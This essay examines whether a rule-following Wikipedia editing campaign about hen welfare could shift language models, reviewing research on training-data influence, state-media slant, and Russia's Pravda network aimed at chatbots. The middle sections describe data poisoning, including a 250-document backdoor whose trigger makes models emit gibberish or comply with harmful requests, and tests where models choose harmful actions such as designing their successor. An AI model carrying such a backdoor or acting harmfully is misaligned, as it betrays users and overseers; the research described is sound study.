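The experiments can't separate the influence of the campaign's writing from that of its subject, as Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge. None of the experiments included welfare text by other writers. If a trade magazine for egg producers had written 118 passages on the same companies' hen policies, those passages would probably have beaten the random controls too, and a model fine-tuned on them would have become better at predicting text about hens.

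In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They used TrackStar to find parts of a large training collection that seemed to affect social reasoning. They then had a model unlearn those parts and compared the result with that of unlearning random material on the same topics.

Advocates want to know whether adding a paragraph about hens to an article that had none will change a model. The natural comparison is the same article before the edit. Brazilek's team deliberately avoided this comparison because the older text would share names and topics with the campaign passages, "weakening the separation between conditions". They used random passages from other articles instead. That is a reasonable way to get a clear signal from MAGIC, but it makes the result less relevant to a campaign, because someone who edits a supermarket's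 article is choosing between adding the paragraph and leaving the article as it was.

The team also never scored a chatbot's answers, which they list as a limitation of the study. They didn't ask the fine-tuned model whether a supermarket was a responsible company and count how often it mentioned hens. They didn't test whether it had become more critical of cages either, although the paper's title refers to "LLM values". The results on general queries suggest that the passages wouldn't make a model bring up hens when someone asks for a store count. Critics of organised editing worry most about broad questions on a company's conduct, which fall somewhere between the two sets of queries.

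Within these limits, the study establishes that a single pass over the campaign's passages was enough to change what a small model predicted. The change was mostly confined to the passages' subject and didn't depend on the order of training. The study also ranked the passages by influence, which is of some practical use to advocates. The passage on the restaurant group's promise about caged hens ranked in the top ten in four of the five training orders. Passages with specific dates, policies and organisations generally ranked high, while scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not. However, the rankings depend on the queries, so a passage would have an advantage if several queries named the company it describes.

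Gnauck belongs to the campaign, and the paper discloses that all three researchers have ties to animal welfare research organisations. These connections are a reason to be careful with the researchers' conclusions about commercial chatbots, which go well beyond the measurements. They cast little doubt on the measurements, which are roughly what one would expect from anyone's text on a distinctive subject.

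### Training dates

Brazilek and colleagues write that the effect on leading models is "already baked into the models people use today". Whether this is true depends partly on when the group made its edits, and the paper doesn't give the dates. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* and *Llama 3.2 1B* give December 2023 as the cutoff for both models' pretraining data, so neither model could have learned from an edit made in 2024 or later. An earlier edit might also be missing from the data if Meta used an old copy of Wikipedia, as Olmo 3's developers did.

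The perplexity figures don't show whether the campaign changed the model. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B predicted the campaign passages better than the control passages. It may have already trained on them, or they may be easier to predict because many describe similar promises in similar words.

Newer models have later training data, so many of them have probably trained on at least some of the edits. Whether the edits changed those models depends on how much the effect weakens when the passages are a tiny part of a huge training set.

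### Dilution in a large model

Brazilek and colleagues estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model than in their experiments. They assume that a document's influence shrinks in proportion to the total amount of training text and grows with the number of times the model trains on it. They imagine a leading model that trains on 15 trillion tokens, upweights Wikipedia by a factor of three and makes three passes over the data, which gives nine exposures to each passage. They compare it with Llama 3.2 1B, which they describe as having trained on about 1 trillion tokens with one exposure to each passage:

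$$\frac{15\text{ trillion}}{3\times 3\times 1\text{ trillion}}\approx 1.7$$

But Meta says it trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. With that figure, the same formula gives about 0.19, which would mean the campaign influences the leading model roughly five times as much as the small one. This suggests that the formula compares the wrong things. The measured influence came from fine-tuning in which every second text was a campaign passage, so the size of Llama's pretraining data is little help in predicting how strong that influence would be elsewhere.

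A fairer comparison starts from the fine-tuning set. The following calculation is this reference's own. It assumes that each of the 118 passages is 200 tokens long and keeps the nine exposures and 15 trillion tokens from the paper:

$$\frac{118\times 200\times 9}{15\text{ trillion}}\approx 1.4\times 10^{-8}$$

The campaign would supply about 14 of every billion training tokens, compared with about half of the text in the fine-tuning experiments, a share roughly 35 million times larger. The campaign's figure assumes nine exposures, which is generous. Olmo 3's training made about 0.7 passes over Wikipedia and used 5.9 trillion tokens in total, which would put the campaign's share at about 3 in a billion. Lengthening the passages to 1,000 tokens would raise both estimates of the campaign's share only fivefold.

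A passage's influence isn't proportional to its share of the training data, so the effect wouldn't necessarily be 35 million times weaker. The leading model in this example trains on each passage nine times, while the fine-tuned model did so only once. But each pretraining step typically covers millions of tokens, so the egg passage has little effect on how the weights change. In the fine-tuning runs, it shared a step with only three other texts, and very little training followed that could overwrite what the model had learned.

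Brazilek and colleagues also argue that other sources reinforce the edits. News stories, trade publications and charities' press releases report the same broken pledges, so the same facts appear many times in the training data of a model trained on the open web. This is probably true, and the repetition makes the model more likely to learn about the pledges, but it also makes Wikipedia less necessary. A model trained on 50 news stories about a supermarket's missed deadline would probably learn about the deadline without the edit. The campaign's effect is only the difference that its own text makes, which is largest when few other sources cover the subject.

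### Rarely discussed facts

A passage's influence on a narrow question depends more on how much text about that subject the model trains on than on the passage's share of all training text. Most of the other 15 trillion tokens are about subjects like football, tax law and computer code, and they do little to change what a model predicts about one supermarket's eggs.

Suppose a model trains on the campaign's passage about a small regional chain nine times and on other texts about the chain's hens only three times. The campaign then supplies three-quarters of the model's exposure to the subject. If the chain were a famous burger company and the model trained on other texts about its hens 20,000 times, the campaign would supply less than 0.05 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two passages that make up the same share of the total training data can have very different effects.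 The campaign's passage may even be the only version of a fact in the training data, for example if its source is a newspaper article behind a paywall.

A model also learns less from a text stating a fact it can already predict. When the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, training pushes up its score for that token with a strength of $1-p$. If the model gives the correct date of an egg pledge a probability of 1 percent, the push is 0.99, but if it gives the date a probability of 99 percent, the push is only 0.01. Chang and colleagues suggest that this effect may be one reason why TrackStar was less likely to find texts stating a fact when the fact was extremely common.

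This helps only so far, because a model can also fail to learn a fact that rarely appears in its training text. Research cited by Sindlinger and colleagues found that models answer questions more accurately when the names in the question and the answer appear together more often in that text. In their own experiments, they left out facts whose two names appeared together fewer than ten times, because they expected a model to have too little evidence to learn them. Their model trained on Wikipedia still got only about a fifth of the remaining facts right, under a strict standard that required success with three different phrasings.

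Those models were far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, and size affects recall. In tests by Chang and colleagues, two models trained on the same text, and the one with 154 million weights recalled 16 percent of facts while the one with 8 billion recalled 32 percent. A leading model could plausibly learn a pledge from fewer exposures. Experiments that plant a known number of documents in pretraining data are a better guide to how many it would need.

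A model can also get a fact right without training on a sentence that states it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported the facts their Wikipedia model had learned, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The retrained model could presumably guess well from related text. A model that has never processed the egg passage might likewise guess that a supermarket promised to go cage-free by 2025, because many other companies did. It would be much less likely to guess that the supermarket had reached only 70 percent.

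A small campaign is most likely to change a model's answers when it adds specific, hard-to-guess facts about organisations that few other sources cover, though relatively few people are likely to ask a chatbot about those organisations. The campaign is much less likely to change how a model describes a famous restaurant chain, and less likely still to change the views it expresses on animal farming in general, because so many other texts discuss both.

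## What larger training experiments show

Brazilek and colleagues gave a finished model a little extra training on the campaign's passages. Other researchers have added measured amounts of slanted text during pretraining, and some then put the models through post-training to test whether the effect lasted. They used Chinese state news, invented praise for car makers, gibberish, and stories about AI systems behaving well or badly. None of them used true, sourced encyclopedia edits, so each result applies to a rule-following campaign only as far as the kind and amount of text are similar.

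### State media in the training data

For *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of text with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

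Waight and colleagues note that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison overstates the state's lead, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied text from both sources in the same way, the state articles had 12 times as many matches. Only 12 percent of the documents that matched state text came from known government or news sites, so most of it had spread by copying. Facts from Wikipedia also spread by copying, but a volunteer, unlike the state, can't instruct hundreds of newspapers to print a text such as the egg passage.

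In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead counted pages on state media outlets' own websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages in the FineWeb datasets. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages and 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl, but 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages.

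Among the English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues applied their 2025 labels to every year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. Much of the late increase came from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Text that stays free to copy makes up a larger share when other text disappears, which presumably helps Wikipedia as well as state media.

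### Training Llama on state news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights. They chose it partly because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on the scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on random Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing pages that overlapped with state text.

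Each copy then went through brief instruction tuning, a type of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked each copy's answer about half the time. After the first copy had trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80 percent of the time.

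The change could be large. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 unscripted articles answered no but described a hybrid system. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts the same as a complete reversal. Random web pages also made the answers more favourable to China, though less so, which suggests that some of the effect came from Chinese text in general. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is therefore a better guide to what the scripts added.

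Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B produced the same main result. The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in English, and much less noticeable on questions about other countries. The effect also shrank when the instruction-tuning examples were translated into Chinese, so the original test may have overstated how much of the slant would remain in an assistant built for Chinese speakers.

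This experiment, like the one by Brazilek and colleagues, is weakened by training the model on the slanted text last, with no other pretraining text mixed in. It also used much more slanted text than a small campaign could supply. Its 6,400 articles, at up to 512 tokens each, total up to 3.3 million tokens, about 140 times the length of the campaign's 118 passages at 200 tokens each.

### Commercial models in different languages

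Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model with state media removed from its training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests they had trained on them.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. On questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for questions about China was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5,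 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

The pattern extended beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their main language's speakers, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The models tested are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the China comparison and the 37-country comparison on the newest models available at publication, and report that the results held.

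None of these tests isolates the effect of state text. People who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly for other reasons, and the state removes criticism as well as adding praise. A rule-following campaign has no comparable power to remove what other people write.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is spoken mostly in one country. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians' passages are fairly consistent in wording, but they are few and in English. The researchers also examined public health information on 41 vaccine schedules and found signs that institutions other than state media can influence models in the same way. This case is closer to a rule-following campaign than state media is, because a vaccine schedule is factual, but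 a health ministry has far more reach than a group of volunteers.

### Brand preferences at different doses

Graf and colleagues mixed slanted text into pretraining from the start and varied the amount. They trained models of five sizes on web pages from Dolma 3, plus short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested each model on 20 new questions about its pair of brands, checking whether it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

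The table gives the change in that preference, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without slanted text. The percentages in the headings are the slanted text's share of pretraining tokens.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
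| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even the smallest dose raised how often the largest model favoured the promoted brand from 52.5 percent to 63.7 percent.

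The smallest dose of slanted text, 0.001 percent, had more effect on larger models, perhaps because they trained on more slanted text in total. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens of training text for each weight, so this dose was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The 65-million-weight model at 0.01 percent and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001 percent both trained on somewhat under 300,000 slanted tokens, and their preferences moved by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. Other comparisons in the table match less closely, but the total amount of slanted text seems to have mattered more than its share.

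Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Raising the dose a hundredfold made almost no difference in the largest model after tuning. The remaining two or three points could be noise, since there were only 60 test questions across the three pairs of brands.

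The questions and answers in the table carried labels, like a chat transcript. Without the labels, the highest dose still moved the largest model's preference by 18.2 points before tuning, but by −0.3 points afterwards. The version without labels is the closest to ordinary prose, and so to a Wikipedia passage.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to change an assistant's opinions with a small amount of text. But Graf and colleagues tested invented claims that one brand is better than another, whereas the egg passage reports what a supermarket promised and did. Their largest model is also tiny by commercial standards. Extrapolating from it suggests that a leading model would keep even less of such a preference, but the figures after tuning don't fall steadily enough to rely on that.

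They also tested what happens when developers use a language model to rewrite web pages into new training text. About two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived, while the rewriting removed text that read less naturally, such as gibberish. A clearly worded sentence about a cage-free pledge would probably survive too. Rewriting could still do harm if it turned "the charity criticised the chain's slow progress" into a plain statement that progress was slow, because the reader would no longer know whose opinion it was.

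### The 250-document result

People who think small campaigns can influence models often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size tested, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

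In further experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Its effect again depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Larger training sets therefore offer less protection than they appear to.

The number of documents in that experiment isn't directly comparable to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' 125 edits, though. All 250 documents trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase, and nothing in the rest of the training data trained it to respond differently. The edits are spread over 115 pages, so a model that trained nine times on the passage about one supermarket would have only nine exposures to that supermarket's pledge.

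The name of a rarely mentioned supermarket is a bit more like a trigger phrase, because there is little text about it other than what the campaign writes. Souly and colleagues' result therefore gives some support to the idea that a campaign can teach a model obscure facts. It doesn't show how many exposures a fact needs, since a date or a percentage may be easier or harder to learn than a burst of gibberish.

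The triggers also weakened as the team continued pretraining on clean text, so the model gradually became less likely to switch to German. The rate of decline varied with how the team had mixed the original documents into training, but they had too few cases to explain why.

### When pretraining outlasts post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a model's attitudes. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varied how the text portrayed AI. For two of the models, they added about 1 percent of extra text written by other language models. One model's extra text described AI systems that behaved safely in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that behaved harmfully.

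The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a safe and a harmful action, for example when designing its own successor. The model trained without extra stories chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on extra stories about safe AI and 51 percent for the one trained on extra stories about harmful AI. On a second set of questions, which the added stories hadn't covered, the stories about safe AI reduced harmful choices from 40 to 6 percent, but the stories about harmful AI made no difference.

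All the models then received the same post-training on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. In a test that also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the safe stories chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. An attitude learned in pretraining had persisted through post-training in a model about five times the size of the largest one that Graf and colleagues trained.

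Contrary to expectation, the model trained on stories about harmful AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, though not as well as the model trained on safe stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already learned to represent it. Adding the harmful stories in other ways did cause lasting harm. So even if an advocate could measure a shift in a pretrained model, the finished assistant might not shift in the same direction.

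The added text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, an average of roughly 2,800 documents per scenario. That amount is feasible for a developer but not for a group of volunteers. The text was also about how an AI assistant behaves, and the test asked the model to act as one. Someone who wants an assistant to care about hens would need evidence from experiments that use text about hens.

Adding the safe stories only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. Some developers save Wikipedia-based text for late in training. If the finding holds for other subjects, that text could matter more than its size suggests.

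### The Pravda network and retrieval

Russia's Pravda network appears to be a real attempt to influence chatbots. It consists of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites have few human readers, and in February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that they seemed to be aimed at AI systems instead.

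A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, came to a very different conclusion. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues argue that such references mostly reflect data voids (subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources) rather than successful manipulation.

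The two audits used different questions and chatbots, so they don't directly contradict each other. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network had spread, which would tend to produce a higher figure. The smaller audit used only 13 prompts, so it could easily have missed subjects on which chatbots do badly.

Later audits have also produced a wide range of results:

- In July 2026 the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52 percent rebutted them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31 percent used the organisation's narratives without mentioning where they came from.
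- In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Access is not the same as endorsement, since a chatbot can quote an outlet in order to correct it.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest figures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers each. GDI, the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so this is not an average for questions about Russia.

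Together, the audits suggest that chatbots are most vulnerable where few reliable sources exist. They provide little evidence about pretraining, because a chatbot can pick up such claims by searching the web, and GDI attributes the problem to retrieval.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval more directly by controlling which documents a model received. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked in several languages and supplied articles from Wikipedia or state media. A model's answers varied most between languages when it received only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. Supplying articles from all the countries involved in a dispute made the answers more consistent.

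Wikipedia articles improved the models' scores in seven of eight comparisons, while state media lowered them in eight of 16. But the researchers took the correct answers from Wikipedia, so the test was almost certain to favour it. The models are also several generations old. Changing the retrieved documents changed the models' answers, which is the more useful result.

This part of the evidence applies quite well to rule-following campaigns. If a small regional supermarket's Wikipedia article is the only page that discusses its eggs, an assistant that retrieves the article will probably rely on it. Unlike the Pravda network's falsehoods, the egg passage is true and links to a source, so the assistant's user gets accurate information.

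### Dose, persistence, and facts versus attitudes

The experiments used very different amounts of text. The table compares these amounts with the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' 118 passages, again assuming that each passage is 200 tokens long and appears nine times in a model's 15 trillion tokens of training. Several figures are estimates based on the published training settings.

| Slanted text | Tokens, counting repeats | Share of training | Exposures to the same message |
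|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues, 6,400 scripted articles | up to 3.3 million | all of an added stage | varies by political topic |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model, lowest dose | 520,000 | 0.001% | about 10,000 short texts |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 250 |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion | about 1% | about 2,800 per scenario |
| Pro-Animal Wikipedians | 210,000 | 0.0000014% | 9 per passage |

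The campaign's share of training is more than a hundred times smaller than the share in any of these experiments, but its total tokens are about half those of the text that created a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion weights. If the amount of text matters more than its share, as both Souly and colleagues' results and the brand experiment suggest, the campaign's size does not rule out an effect. The difference shown in the last column is a bigger obstacle, because the other researchers repeated one message hundreds or thousands of times, while the campaign makes a different factual point about each company.

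It is harder to predict whether a learned preference will last. A preference between brands mostly disappeared after instruction tuning at doses of up to 0.1 percent, while a preference for safe behaviour survived at 1 percent. The larger dose may explain the difference, but so may the larger model, the different subject, or that the text about safe behaviour described the same role the model was playing. Nobody has tested a range of doses on one subject in a large model with full post-training.

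None of the experiments measured whether a model retains a true fact that somebody added to its training data, and post-training may affect facts and attitudes differently. Developers often train assistants to be even-handed, which would tend to weaken a preference for Citroën or a hostile view of egg producers, but they have no reason to remove the fact that a supermarket promised cage-free eggs by 2025.

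This is another reason to expect a campaign to be better at teaching a model obscure facts than at changing its sympathies. Advocates might still find that worthwhile, since a user who learns about a missed deadline from the model can form their own opinion.

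## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A rule-following campaign could in principle cause someone to learn from a chatbot that a supermarket missed its egg deadline, or to come away vaguely disliking the supermarket without knowing why. The second result gives that person more reason to complain, so the campaign's defenders and critics both need some account of where fair persuasion stops. Wikipedia's editors have drawn their own line in several disputes about organised groups, none of which was mainly about AI.

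### The skeptics' training group

Guerrilla Skepticism on Wikipedia trains volunteers off-site to write about science and pseudoscience. Its founder, Susan Gerbic, edits under her own name but won't publish a list of members. In January 2022, an editor called GeneralNotability asked Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee to examine the group. In the request, which appears in the committee's *Skepticism and coordinated editing/Preliminary statements*, GeneralNotability asked whether groups that organise mainly off-site are acceptable at all and, if not, how they differ from an edit-a-thon, where people meet to edit together.

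The group was much larger than the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. One critic counted 1,899 pages with about 101 million views in total, and complained that Gerbic had refused to discuss how outsiders could assess the group's overall effect. Critics also disliked a technique Gerbic taught as "backwards editing", in which an editor starts with a source and looks for articles to cite it in. The source was often *Skeptical Inquirer*, a magazine Gerbic writes for. She replied that over a thousand of the group's pages didn't cite it, and that the group would try to use it only on fringe topics or where no other reliable source existed. She kept the membership private because believers in fringe ideas had harassed the group for years.

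Another editor, Johnuniq, had asked the critics for examples of bad content. They had shown him many passages that probably gave a subject too much space, but none with original research or a misleading presentation. One would expect roughly this complaint about a group whose members follow the rules and share an outlook.

The committee closed the case on 2 March 2022, according to JPxG (2022) in *Skeptics given heavenly judgement*, a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. The committee barred one editor from writing about living people connected with skepticism, and told him and two others to behave better. One participant said there was no evidence that the barred editor belonged to the group. The committee only gave the group advice. According to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*, the committee thought that a presence on the site, perhaps as a WikiProject,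 would create more transparency and let other editors comment on the training. It didn't order Gerbic to name her members, stop training people off the site or stop choosing subjects to suit the cause.

### Requests from a Discord channel

The committee was much harsher in December 2024. Tech for Palestine, the pro-Palestinian group, had run a channel about Wikipedia on the chat service Discord. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) reports that the committee banned one editor from the whole site and another from the subject of Israel and Palestine. Both had made edits "after off-wiki canvassing requests". The committee also found that the first had encouraged others to evade the rule that only accounts with 500 edits and 30 days' experience may edit in that area. Two more editors lost access to the area for evading the same rule.

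People sometimes confuse these sanctions with a separate case that ended in January 2025, when the committee banned eight editors from both sides of the dispute. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* lists the misconduct involved: overriding one another's changes, closing a debate unilaterally, insults and misrepresenting sources. All of that happened on Wikipedia itself. The decision also created an unusual penalty, which Bri (2025) describes in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*. An editor under it may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to pages on the conflict. This limit applies whether or not anything is wrong with a particular edit.

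In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors from the site for coordinating outside it, partly on evidence unconnected with Tech for Palestine. By then it had reviewed a 244-page dossier of screenshots from the Discord channel. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025), it took no action against several people named there who had made only a few edits and then stopped, and it found no wrongdoing by another. So appearing in the channel was not an offence in itself. The committee pursued both sides. A motion from January 2024, also on the Arbitration Committee noticeboard, describes banned editors who had been asking others to join discussions and make edits on their behalf to promote a pro-Israel view.

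Some of the channel's work looked a lot like a rule-following campaign. An organiser supplied a list of celebrities who had signed a letter calling for a ceasefire and a template sentence to add to each one's article. Volunteers also added ceasefire resolutions to the articles on cities that had passed them. Members drafted a passage for the article on the supermarket chain Lidl about customers' complaints that shops in France and Belgium had labelled Israeli products as coming from other countries. An editor told Jewish Journal that a celebrity's view on a ceasefire rarely belonged in a biography and that cities pass resolutions all the time. Other editors later removed many of the template sentences, though some remained.

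The published reasons for the sanctions concern requests and evasion of the 500-edit rule, and don't mention the content of those sentences. An animal group that added an accurate sentence about eggs to the Lidl article would be choosing facts the way this campaign did, but not necessarily doing what the committee punished.

### Larry Sanger's post

In 2026 Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger proposed a WikiProject on intellectual diversity, and editors debated whether to allow it. He linked to the debate for his 91,000 followers on X. His wording was fairly neutral: he said many people were opposed and many in favour. But when a follower asked about joining, he replied that answering might get him blocked. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* quotes the editor who closed the ban discussion, who found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed and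 wasn't there to build an encyclopedia. Many participants also thought he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities.

An administrator had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months earlier. But someone banned him before the required 72 hours of discussion had passed, so editors had to lift the ban and impose it again afterwards. Sanger called it mob rule. In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he blames a small clique of anonymous administrators.

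Techdirt and 404 Media both explain that his proposal and its political aims were permissible. The problem was whom he told about the debate and when he told them. An outside invitation reaches an audience the sender has chosen, and other editors can't easily see who received it or what else the sender told them.

Sanger had also acted openly, using his own name, stating his goal and posting in public. He was still banned, while the skeptics' group, which hid its membership, received advice. Wikipedia seems to treat interference with its discussions as more serious than a volunteer group's failure to announce itself. This makes sense for a site that relies on discussion, but it protects participants better than it protects readers.

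### Whether Wikipedia forbids all off-site coordination

Commentators disagree about what these rulings imply for groups like the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. Jewish Journal states that Wikipedia prohibits all off-site coordination of editing. The Jerusalem Post says coordination by email and social media is against the site's standards. One reader of the summary by Brazilek and colleagues warned that a group trying to "influence decisions" would break the rule on meatpuppetry, and another replied that the rule is about bringing new people into a dispute.

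Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy bans recruiting people to influence decisions, but not every change to an article counts as a decision. The policy's summary describes the offence as supporting "your side of a debate", and a broader reading would also forbid edit-a-thons and the medical school courses. The Arbitration Committee supported the narrower reading in another case, when it reminded an editor who had misused private messages that off-wiki communication "is allowed in most circumstances", according to its noticeboard. Wikipedia's essay on off-wiki policy discussion goes further and describes such talk as sometimes essential, though the essay is not a binding rule.

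The offence seems somewhat broader than recruiting people into arguments. The December 2024 sanctions were for making edits after requests, which covers more than joining a vote. Nearly everything in the area of those edits is in dispute, so the committee may have treated a request to edit there as a request to take sides. It relied on private evidence, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. According to another editor, one of the banned editors thought the committee had failed to distinguish acting on a request from happening to make the same edit.

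The policy also mentions experienced editors who were sanctioned because they had not "consistently exercised independent judgment". This is probably its most useful phrase for an organised group. A trainer may teach a volunteer how to find sources on hen welfare and suggest supermarkets as a neglected subject. The volunteer should then read the article and decide whether it needs a sentence on hen welfare. A trainer who hands out a finished sentence and a list of a hundred pages leaves the volunteer little to judge.

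How the group handles a dispute also matters. Suppose a volunteer adds the egg passage and another editor removes it. If the group sends a second volunteer to restore the passage or support it on the talk page, that is meatpuppetry, even if the passage is accurate. The group can still ask for outside opinions through Wikipedia's own channels, which aren't addressed only to its supporters.

### Three theories of manipulation

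A group could follow all of Wikipedia's rules and still mislead people, or break one through ignorance without misleading anyone, so the rules don't settle the moral question. Robert Noggle's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the main theories of manipulation into three families.

On the first theory, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason. A subliminal advertisement would be the clearest example, because viewers can't weigh a message they don't know they have seen. However, much ordinary manipulation requires the victim to think. A swindler supplies false premises and relies on the victim to reason correctly from them. The theory is also too broad, since a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works partly through disgust, and many people would call it a fair warning.

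The second family treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle defended a version of this view in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He argued that there are ideals for belief, desire and emotion, such as believing what the evidence supports and fearing what is dangerous. A manipulator tries to move someone away from what the manipulator takes to be those ideals. This explains how someone can manipulate others with a true statement. A publicist who knows that a company's broken promise is trivial, but presents it as a scandal, is trying to make readers care more than he thinks they should.

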